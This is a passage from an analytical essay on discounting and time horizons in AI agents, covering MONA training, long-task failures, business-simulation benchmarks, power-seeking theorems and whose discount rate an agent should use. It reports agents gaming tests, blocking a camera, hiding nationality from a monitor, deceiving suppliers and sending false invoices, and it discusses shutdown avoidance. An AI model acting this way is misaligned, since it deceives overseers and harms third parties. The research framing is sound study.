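Very long episodes are also impractical. A developer who wants an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year can't run thousands of year-long trials. The developer can instead reward the agent today for actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit, deliberately using short episodes to create a long-term aim. Carlsmith warns that such judgments are noisier than real outcomes. An evaluator may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not that it will also harm people outside the company. Training could then reward several different long-term goals equally.

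Carlsmith also argues that people can often get long-term results from an AI with short-term aims. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The AI cares only about the reward for the next step it proposes. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to propose steps that really work. This approach fails if the AI can persuade the person to reward steps that only look good.

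### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds expected later rewards to the immediate one, MONA replaces them with a judgment made now. The agent chooses the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

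where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent optimises as if γ were 0, and its foresight has to come from the overseer. The overseer must base approval on whether the plan seems good, and not on what happened after the agent carried it out.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 at the first step, but the program then earns 1 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training therefore rewards easy tests more, by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA ignores the second step when it trains the first, so easy tests have no advantage, and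 a little approval for thoroughness makes thorough tests the better choice.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then poor programs that passed them. It earned more measured reward than under MONA, but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. They ran each method ten times. Both used the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from the horizon.

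In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little money was left. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. Under MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its performance.

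The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. A camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent can block its view and push in a second. The extra box is worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera pays whenever there is time for it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures from the released results for agents with a neural network:

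| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised in this grid, and found that a longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon at which it did well without cheating. The experiment directly tested how a training horizon affects behaviour, but it measured cheating in one task, not a preference between sooner and later benefits.

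### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because, when the reward may be faulty, people can't reliably tell a brilliant move they don't understand from a harmful one.

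The method also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. MONA gets closer to ordinary reinforcement learning the more approval depends on outcomes.

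Approval, like a rater's score, brings the overseer's time preference into training. Two overseers who both set γ to 0 would train different agents if one looked decades ahead and the other only a year.

MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide for plans over several steps, but it does not ensure that the finished model has short-term values. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still pursue such plans if its developers have given it a character that favours them. A model that learned a long-term aim from human writing could presumably do so too.

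An overseer can't judge every step perfectly, so developers would probably train a separate model to give the approval. Heath tried this in the box-pushing grid with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

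In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it. That advice now looks harder to defend. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes despite instructions not to and after reasoning explicitly about how to fool the grader. But some of this cheating takes only one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the answers to its tests, and MONA does not prevent cheating of that kind.

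## What happens when an agent runs for longer than it was trained to?

Training attempts end after a certain number of turns or hours, but a deployed agent may keep working for months. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists typical problems such as losing track of earlier decisions, drifting from the goal, and declaring a half-finished job done.

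Most of these failures are mismanagement, where the agent can't keep a long task under control. An agent could also handle the task competently and still cause harm because it is short-sighted, giving late consequences too little weight. Better memory helps an agent that forgets its plan, but short-sightedness needs a different remedy because the agent may remember the plan and still prefer the early gain.

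### A factory that skips its maintenance

Suppose developers train an agent to run a factory, rewarding each quarter's decisions only for that quarter's profit, and then leave it in charge for years. Servicing the machines costs 10 a quarter. If the agent misses any service during a year, the machines break down in the fourth quarter and the repair costs 60. Later services can't undo the damage, but the repair makes the machines as good as new.

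| Quarter | Profit if it skips every service, compared with servicing |
|---|---|
| 1 | +10 |
| 2 | +10 |
| 3 | +10 |
| 4 | −50 |
| Whole year | −20 |

In the first quarter the agent skips the service because that saves 10. After that, the breakdown will happen whatever the agent does, so each further skip saves another 10. Even in the fourth quarter, the agent loses 50 by skipping but would lose 60 by paying for a service that no longer helps. Each quarterly decision looks right, but after ten years the factory is 200 worse off.

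The agent neglects servicing because its reward stops at the end of the quarter. Ordinary impatience wouldn't produce this result. With a discount factor of γ per quarter, skipping the servicing is worth 10 + 10γ + 10γ² − 50γ³ at the start of the year, which is positive only if γ is below about 0.782, or an annual discount rate above about 167%. An owner who discounted profits at 100% a year would still pay for the servicing.

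### How to tell the two failures apart

A breakdown every winter could mean that the agent lost its service schedule or that it kept the schedule and ignored it. The accounts would be the same in both cases.

The owner could ask the agent, before it skips a service, when the machines will break down and what the repair will cost. If it answers correctly and skips anyway, it hasn't forgotten. But models' stated reasons often have little to do with their choices, so a better test would be to change when the cost falls. The owner could charge the agent 15 immediately for each missed service, instead of 60 in the fourth quarter. Skipping all four services would still cost 60 a year, and the agent would have just as many decisions to make. A short-sighted agent would start servicing the machines, because each skipped service would now lose it 5 in the same quarter, while an agent that can't keep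 track of the schedule would go on missing services.

The immediate charge could also teach an agent that had never understood why the machines broke down, so the two tests work best together. The kind of mistake also helps tell the two problems apart, because a confused agent should sometimes service a machine twice or order parts it already has, whereas a short-sighted agent's mistakes nearly all favour early profit.

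Researchers who study long tasks have mostly looked for mismanagement. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. None of their seven failure categories covers an agent that understands a later harm but discounts it. In one of their examples, an agent deletes a database backup before the data transfer has finished. They class this as a planning error, and it probably is one, but an agent that cared little about a possible later failure might do the same.

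### Fixed deadlines and moving horizons

An agent's horizon can be a fixed date or a span that moves forward as the agent runs. The difference hardly matters in a short task but matters a great deal in the factory.

Suppose the agent counts all profits equally until the end of the third quarter of year ten and ignores any after that. It services the machines for nine years, because a missed service would cost it more than it saved. In the last three quarters it skips every service, gains 30, and leaves its successor with a serious but one-time breakdown that costs 60.

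An agent that always looks three quarters ahead does worse. At the start of each year it can see the savings from skipping but not the breakdown in the fourth quarter, so it skips. A quarter later it can see the breakdown but can no longer prevent it. The factory loses 20 a year for as long as the agent runs.

With one more quarter of foresight, the moving horizon causes no loss. In the second quarter this agent can see the first quarter of next year but not the breakdown that would follow, so it plans to skip that service. When next year arrives, it can see the breakdown and pays for the service after all. It keeps making this bad plan but never carries it out. The agent with the fixed deadline sticks to its plan, including the neglect at the end. The first agent's changes of plan fit Strotz's result, since a moving cut-off depends only on the delay and isn't exponential.

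It is unclear which of these a language model acquires from training with a limit of, say, 50 turns. It might learn that work ends at turn 50, or that only the next 50 turns matter, or nothing about the limit. The software around the model, which Chen and colleagues call the harness, may also summarise the work so far and restart the model when its context window fills up. A model that had learned to hurry towards the end of an episode could then hurry before every restart, or never reach the point at which it hurries.

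### When short training carries over to long tasks

Experiments on task length have produced mixed results. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used sets of tasks that needed the same reasoning at every step and differed only in the number of steps. Increasing the number of steps alone made reinforcement learning unstable.

If an untrained model picks the right action 80% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 10-step task in about 11% of attempts and a 30-step task in about 0.12%. On the longer task, it almost never earns a reward to learn from. When an attempt fails, training discourages the correct actions in it along with the wrong one.

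The remedies in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* were to let the model bundle several moves into one action, or to split the goal into subgoals. A model that gets 80% of three-move bundles right would again have an 11% chance of completing the 30-move task. Training became more stable, and models trained this way did better on tasks longer than any they had practised. In an example from *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45.

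*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. The agents processed tables of data in 4, 8 or 16 steps. At each step the agent saw all the tables so far and chose between two actions, while a separate program did the calculations. The table below gives the share of 20 tasks that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, completed.

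| Training and view | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 4 steps, sees all tables | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Trained on the same length as the test, sees all tables | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Trained on 4 steps, sees only the relevant table's contents | not reported | 100% | 90% |

On steps 5 to 16 of the 16-step tasks, the model trained on 4 steps chose the right action 50.4% of the time when every table was visible. Choosing at random between the two actions would give 50%. By the final step, there were about four times as many visible tables as there had ever been in training. When the researchers hid the contents of the irrelevant tables, the model's accuracy rose to 98.3%.

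The hidden view gave the model help it wouldn't normally have, because the testing program knew which table the next step needed. But another experiment also suggests that clutter, rather than length, is the main problem. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on full 16-step tasks with the irrelevant contents hidden. It completed all 50 test tasks in that view and none when it could see everything, and two further training runs gave the same result. A much larger model, with 27 billion parameters and no training on these tasks, completed 16 of 20 at full length with every table visible, so running for longer doesn't inevitably cause the failure.

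### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), Dang, Just and Jia trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 runs in which a stronger model completed tasks by typing commands. They trained four versions on the same runs, cutting the runs off at a different length for each, then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a standard test.

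| Demonstrations cut after | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 tokens | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 tokens | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 tokens | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

The agent trained on the shortest demonstrations tended to give up after an error. In one data collection task on a web page, it saw that the output was wrong but either dismissed the problem as acceptable or corrected a later report without fixing the data. A simple explanation is that it had seldom seen anyone recover from a mistake. Because the demonstrations were cut at 4,096 tokens, it also saw only short ones through to the end, which may have taught it that tasks finish quickly.

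The agent trained on the longest demonstrations was better at recovering. It repaired an old Fortran program in seven of eight attempts, compared with two for the agent trained on the shortest. But it kept working when it should have stopped. On the web-page task, it often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting issue, and broke the program while trying to fix it. The average successful run grew from 10.8 rounds of commands to 12.7 when the cut-off rose from 12,288 tokens to 16,384.

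Dang and colleagues describe this as a move from too little persistence to too much. The averages support that description better than the individual tasks do. In a task that used the text editor Vim, the agent with the shortest demonstrations took 28 rounds, the most of any agent. On the web-page task, the agent with a cut-off of 8,192 tokens did best, succeeding in all eight attempts. The agents with the shortest cut-off and the supposedly ideal cut-off of 12,288 did worst, with two and three successes respectively.

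Long demonstrations don't have to produce this excess. When the researchers trained a model first on demonstrations cut at 8,192 tokens and then on the long ones, up to 16,384 tokens, it succeeded 123 times instead of 110. Keeping only the three quarters of the long demonstrations that were already most predictable to the model raised the number of successes to 126. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training, since each stage went through its data twice.

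### Why the results differ

The tasks in these experiments get longer in different ways. A longer Sudoku puzzle has more empty cells in the same 81-cell grid, and solving it mostly means applying the same rules more often. In the table-processing tasks, the right choice depends on the same kind of information at every step, but the amount of irrelevant information around it grows. In the command-line tasks, the later stages need skills that the early ones don't, such as finding out why something failed. Training on short tasks should therefore carry over best in Sudoku. WisPaper reports that the Sudoku models struggled when a puzzle needed a technique they hadn't practised, which fits this explanation. The training methods also differed, so task structure may not fully explain the results.

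*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more formal condition. Agents that have learned to reach nearby goals should be able to reach distant ones if they choose the same actions for a distant goal as for a waypoint along the route. For example, a driver going from Leeds to London can first drive to Sheffield as if it were the destination. In Sudoku, a digit that is right for the next cell is also right for the finished puzzle.

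The factory doesn't meet this condition. Skipping the service gives the best results for one quarter, but the best plan for a decade doesn't start that way. An agent could therefore carry over what it learned perfectly and still be short-sighted, because it would repeat its quarterly strategy for as many years as it runs. None of these experiments offered an agent an early gain that led to a later loss, so they are evidence only about mismanagement.

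Developers can also train agents on gradually longer attempts. *h1* (2025) chains simple problems into longer ones and makes the chains harder as training goes on. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a model to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take an agent 12 hours. They first trained it on long demonstrations split into overlapping pieces, which increased the number of turns per attempt from about 115 to 733. Because the work needed this much persistence, the average score on 20 papers rose from 38.6% to 55.9%. They then stopped each attempt at a time limit, graded whatever it had produced, and raised the limit in stages, which increased the score to 62.6%.

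### A year in the vending-machine business

Business simulations resemble the factory more closely, because buying stock or upsetting a supplier can affect profits long afterwards. In the first version of *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model ran a simulated vending machine. Failures typically began when the agent misunderstood its situation, for instance by thinking an order had arrived when it hadn't. It then got stuck in loops of irrelevant actions or abandoned the business. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model at the time, had runs that failed badly. The breakdowns usually came well after the model's memory had filled up, so a lack of space didn't directly explain them.

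Newer models do far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each agent a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, from a starting sum of $500. Models that regularly abandoned their businesses couldn't earn this much. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

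The missing $47,000 could reflect poor negotiation, lost orders or too little investment early in the year, and the final balance doesn't show which. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation with machines at several sites, makes the same criticism of final scores and notes that some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also judges agents by their accumulated balance, but it makes the suppliers' economics reproducible, which should make it easier to change one delayed cost and rerun the same business.

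The three models in the September test all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A firm that expected to need its suppliers for decades would have a financial reason as well as a moral one not to do this. But the simulation ends after a year and the score counts only the money in the bank. A perfectly patient agent trying to maximize that score might also cheat its suppliers, especially in the last month, so the deception doesn't show that the models are short-sighted. A better test of a model's patience would continue the business for some months past the announced end, or add the value of its stock and supplier relationships to the score.

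### Three days with real money

Tests with real businesses have been much shorter. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They made no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, and the invoices in the test came to $12,431. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. An agent might sleep that much because it was waiting for customers or because it had given up.

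In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All fifteen lost money in 77 hours. A business that sold printed programmes for funerals made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

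An agent that spent nothing would have beaten them all. A new shop may need weeks to earn back what it spends, so seventy-seven hours is too short to tell whether money spent on advertising was wasted or invested. The score counts it as a loss either way, which is the same flaw as in the factory's quarterly reward. Developers who used this score to train or choose between agents would favour ones that avoid any investment that takes longer than three days to pay off.

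### Looking further ahead than anyone intended

An agent can also be too patient for its job. Suppose the factory's owner plans to close it in December, and a new machine costs 100 and saves 30 a year for ten years. An agent that counts all ten years values the machine at 300 and buys it. The owner gets one year's saving and loses 70. The agent may have a longer horizon than the owner, perhaps because of a beyond-episode goal, without being hostile or confused.

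More worryingly, patient agents may tend to accumulate resources and resist being switched off, whatever their goals. Alex Turner and four colleagues expressed this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a given situation as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. To measure it, they take the best return the agent could get from that point onwards under each of many possible reward functions, then average and scale the results.

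An invented example shows how γ affects an agent's choice. If the agent turns left, it enters room A on the next step and stays there forever. If it turns right, it spends one step in a corridor that gives no reward, then chooses room B, C or D and stays there. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. On average, the reward is 0.5 in room A and 0.75 in the best of the other three, so turning right offers more power but delays the reward by one step. Turning right is best only if γ times the best reward among B, C and D is higher than the reward in A, which has a probability of 0.75γ.

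| γ | Share of cases in which turning right is best |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.3% |

Once γ is above two thirds, most possible rewards make it optimal to choose the side with more options. As γ approaches 1, the loss from the detour shrinks to nothing and only the number of rooms matters. If room A stands for being switched off, and the agent can reach B, C and D only while it is running, then most rewards make it optimal to avoid being switched off. Money matters for a similar reason, since an agent with more of it can usually reach more outcomes.

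The theorems replace the random draw with a more general argument about symmetry. For each reward function that makes the smaller set of options best, exchanging rewards between outcomes produces at least as many reward functions that make the larger set best. This requires the larger set to contain an equivalent of every option in the smaller one. When γ is close to 1, the relevant outcomes are the ones the agent can remain in.

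The main objection is that these results concern optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Counting reward functions shows what a perfect agent would do if someone picked its reward in an unbiased way. Developers don't pick rewards like that, and training finds one policy based on whatever the agent happened to try. An agent that never encountered a way to prevent its own shutdown may never learn to look for one, even with γ at 1. Turner later argued that trained agents may not pursue reward, which further weakens the link between these results and trained agents.

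This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast. They are still relevant, because training pushes an agent towards higher reward, and a more capable agent should find more of the strategies that achieve it. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and required only that changing an agent's parameters could easily redirect it towards different outcomes. Experiments would have to show whether the training of language models meets that condition. The MONA camera experiment doesn't settle this, because training directly rewarded the extra box that blocking the camera made possible, so the agents didn't have to seek power for its general usefulness.

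A more direct test would give an agent a job with a clear end date and a chance to acquire something that is useful only after that date, such as a password that starts working the following week. An agent that cares only about the job has no reason to take the password. The researchers would also need to offer a password that never works, because an agent that takes both may just have a habit of collecting things.

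## Whose patience should an agent use when it decides for other people?

The agent that buys a ten-year machine for a factory due to close in December is too patient for its owner. Another owner might want that purchase, so whether an agent is too patient depends on whose patience it should use. Suppose one agent manages a nurse's savings, another runs the repair fund for a block of flats, and a third drafts a cost-benefit analysis of a flood wall for a government agency.

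| Source of the discount rate | Nurse's savings | Repair fund | Flood wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | What she spends, saves and borrows | Which repairs residents have paid for | Market returns on savings |
| Considered wishes | The retirement she wants when she thinks it over | What residents would accept after discussion | What citizens think they owe later generations |
| Law or official guidance | Limits on pension withdrawals, but no rate | The building's own rules | The government's discount rate |

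The remaining candidate is the developer's default, meaning whatever the agent does when nobody gives it a rate.

### One person's savings

The nurse receives a bonus of $1,000. It would grow to about $3,240 in 30 years in a pension fund that earns 4% a year above inflation. If the assistant infers a discount rate of 10% from her past choices, it values that future sum at about $186 today and leaves the bonus for her to spend. At a rate of 2%, it values the same sum at about $1,790 and invests the bonus.

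Her past choices are weak evidence for the 10%, since unpaid rent or a costly overdraft can make even a patient person take early money. She may also regret some of those choices. The choice she would make after seeing the figures is a better guide, since it is her money and her old age. Her record still matters in practice, because if she often runs out of cash before payday, some of the bonus should go where she can reach it.

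The developer's default level of patience has the weakest claim. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to make all of a user's decisions, then offered the user a refund for waiting longer for an appointment. For a 60-minute wait, the refund at which a model accepted half the time ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the user asked in the first person, this refund fell to €6.74 for Claude and rose from €1.82 to €4.41 for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.3, it was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese, and it is hard to see why the language should change the value of a user's time. These figures measure the price of an hour's inconvenience rather than a discount rate, and the models are old by now.

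### Predicting impatience

An assistant can also use a discount factor to predict what someone will do, which is different from deciding what is good for them. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that nudge people towards a distant goal, such as keeping up physical therapy, when a nearer distraction tempts them. A nudge makes the person more patient for one step. Unnecessary nudges are annoying, so the assistant has to predict when the person would reach the goal unaided.

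The simulated people in the study discounted hyperbolically, weighting a reward D steps away by 1/(1+kD). Planning with that formula is slow, so Moore and colleagues replaced it with an exponential factor of 1/(1+k) per step. The two formulas agree one step ahead, but the exponential gives less weight to everything later. The assistant therefore underestimates the person's patience, which leads to some unnecessary nudges but no missed ones.

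If k is 0.25, for example, the assistant's discount factor is 0.8. A goal worth 1 after five steps is worth 0.44 to the person now, but the assistant values it at 0.33. If a distraction is worth 0.4 now, the person would hold out for the goal, but the assistant nudges them anyway. Under an older approximation, which uses a factor of e^(−k), the goal is worth only 0.29, so the assistant would also nudge them needlessly when the distraction is worth 0.3.

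The proof that the assistant never misses a necessary nudge assumes a predictable environment and an assistant that expects its nudges to work perfectly. Moore and colleagues relaxed several of their assumptions in simulations where the assistant had to learn how the environment worked. In these simulations, the assistant did better with the simple factor than with an approximation of the true hyperbolic formula. The approximation predicted people's valuations more accurately, but the assistant missed more necessary nudges when using it.

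In these simulations the distant goal is always worth the most, so the assistant is right to push people toward it. A real patient, however, might skip an exercise because it hurts. The method can help someone reach a goal they have chosen, but it can't show that the goal is the right one. For the nurse, this suggests that the agent should use her observed impatience to predict when she will dip into her savings, and her considered wishes to decide whether to try to talk her out of it.

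### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists draw a similar distinction between two kinds of elected representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for whatever he or she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as both delegates and trustees. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. They then chose ten contested policies, such as higher immigration, and five on which experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, and also wrote an opposite version of each. As a delegate, each model predicted how the person in a biography would vote.

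As a trustee, it scored the person's wellbeing from 0 to 100 under a yes vote and under a no vote, for each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores with a discount factor α:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted yes if that total was higher for yes than for no. In a simpler version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the total was

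U = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

where w is the weight on the short term. One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. It scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes yes whenever the long term gets more than half the weight.

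On the contested policies, Fulay and colleagues compared these votes with each model's default opinion. To get that opinion, they asked the model whether the policy would benefit society and did not mention a voter. The trustee figures are for the case where the long term is weighted heavily.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's opinion | Trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
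| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. The shift was largest for Republican voters, whose votes matched the model's opinion 19% of the time under a delegate and 62% under a trustee. The match rate fell slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%, and rose from 54% to 76% for voters who earned less than $50,000.

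On the five policies with an expert consensus, the trustee voted with the experts more often than the delegate did, by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku. For GPT-4o mini, the trustee voted with the experts less often than the delegate did, mainly because the model's answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on almost every consensus policy, so both results could come from votes shifting towards the models' opinions. To distinguish better-informed votes from votes that merely match the model's opinions, researchers would need policies on which the model disagrees with the experts.

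The trustee role also changes more than the weight on the future. GPT-4o predicted that another imaginary Republican, Margaret, would oppose a state pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote scores of 85 and 90 for her, and a no vote 50 and 40. Yes wins at every value of w, so patience didn't cause the change. The model was now estimating Margaret's finances instead of predicting her politics. Because she is imaginary, nobody can ask her whether the pension would have been good for her.

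### Autonomy and welfare

The argument for a delegate is that people are entitled to run their own lives, even if they do it badly. The results for Republican voters strengthen this argument, because a trustee's mistakes may all favour the trustee's own politics. But copying someone's choices doesn't always respect the person. If the nurse asks the assistant to stop her from spending her savings, an assistant that imitates her spending ignores her request. Fulay and colleagues connect this problem with sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

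Defenders of an agent that acts as a trustee can argue that people are often misinformed or tempted, and that a good financial adviser doesn't just follow orders. But a model's score for someone's wellbeing in 25 years is a guess that nobody has checked against how a real person's life turned out. Human advisers guess too, but a model can apply the same bias to millions of people.

When a decision mostly affects the user, it seems best for the agent to offer its own judgment, as a trustee would, but carry out the user's choice, as a delegate would. The agent can tell the nurse that she is likely to regret spending the bonus, and then do what she decides. If she has asked for a cooling-off period, the agent should enforce it before acting on her decision.

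Autonomy is a much weaker argument when the consequences fall on someone else. People who will live behind the flood wall in 2100 haven't expressed any preferences, so no agent can be their delegate. In *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, Brody and Hughston (2018) say we must discount for later generations "as if one were a trustee for the future", though they add that nobody can be expected to live entirely for posterity.

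### Averaging different discount rates

The repair fund has to serve residents who disagree. An obvious compromise is to average their discount rates, but averaging the discount factors gives a very different answer. Weitzman averaged the factors when he combined market returns of 1% and 7% into a single rate for a century. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, show how the result changes with the length of time if the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous discounting, the weight after t years is e^(−rt), and the single rate that matches the average weight is

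R = −ln(average weight) / t

| Years | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 3.96% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 0.018 | practically zero | 0.009 | 1.2% |

Discounting at 4%, the average of the two rates, would give a benefit in 100 years a weight of 0.018, a tenth of the figure in the table. The matching rate falls over time, as it does with an uncertain yearly risk, but only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate were drawn again every year, high and low years would tend to cancel out, and the matching rate would stay at 3.96%.

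By the same arithmetic, if one resident discounts at 1% a year and another at 7%, the patient resident accounts for 99.8% of their combined weight at 100 years. Brody and Hughston show that the long-run rate of any finite group of exponential discounters approaches that of its most patient member. If the rates in a large population follow an exponential distribution with mean L, the average discount factor at time t is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1+Lt), even though no individual discounts hyperbolically.

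Weitzman's average isn't necessarily right for a group. In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) distinguish uncertainty about the economy from disagreement about values, and say they need different treatment. Someone unsure whether investments will earn 1% or 7% may eventually find out, but two residents who differ in patience may go on differing.

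### Why a group changes its mind

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give an example of how that disagreement can lead people to reverse a joint plan. Two people share everything and have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option has a combined value of 10 + 10 = 20, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are one day further away, the first is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the second 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when the day comes, they will take the 10.

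Although each person alone is time-consistent, the pair isn't, because the impatient person's weight shrinks faster as the options move into the future. The pair acts as if its discount factor were 0.65 for a delay from today to tomorrow, about 0.68 for the next day, and almost 0.8 for a one-day delay starting ten days from now.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem extends beyond adding up values. If people with different discount factors share the same stream of benefits, every method of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless it follows just one person or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. Voting doesn't solve the problem, since majorities can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A. In laboratory experiments where one person chose for others with different discount factors, three quarters of the choosers favoured the present in this way and fewer than 2% were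 consistent.

Millner and Heal point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can be time-consistent if it stops applying the same rule afresh at every date. In the example, the pair could keep the weights from the first day. On the second day they would count the impatient person at 0.5 and the patient one at 0.8, and they would wait for the 15 as planned.

*Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) shows that if a group's policy can't depend on the date, any efficient policy is the favourite of one member. The theorem assumes that every member has a different discount factor and that any situation can follow any other, so the situation never reveals how much time has passed. An efficient compromise would favour impatient members early and patient members later, which such a policy can't do.

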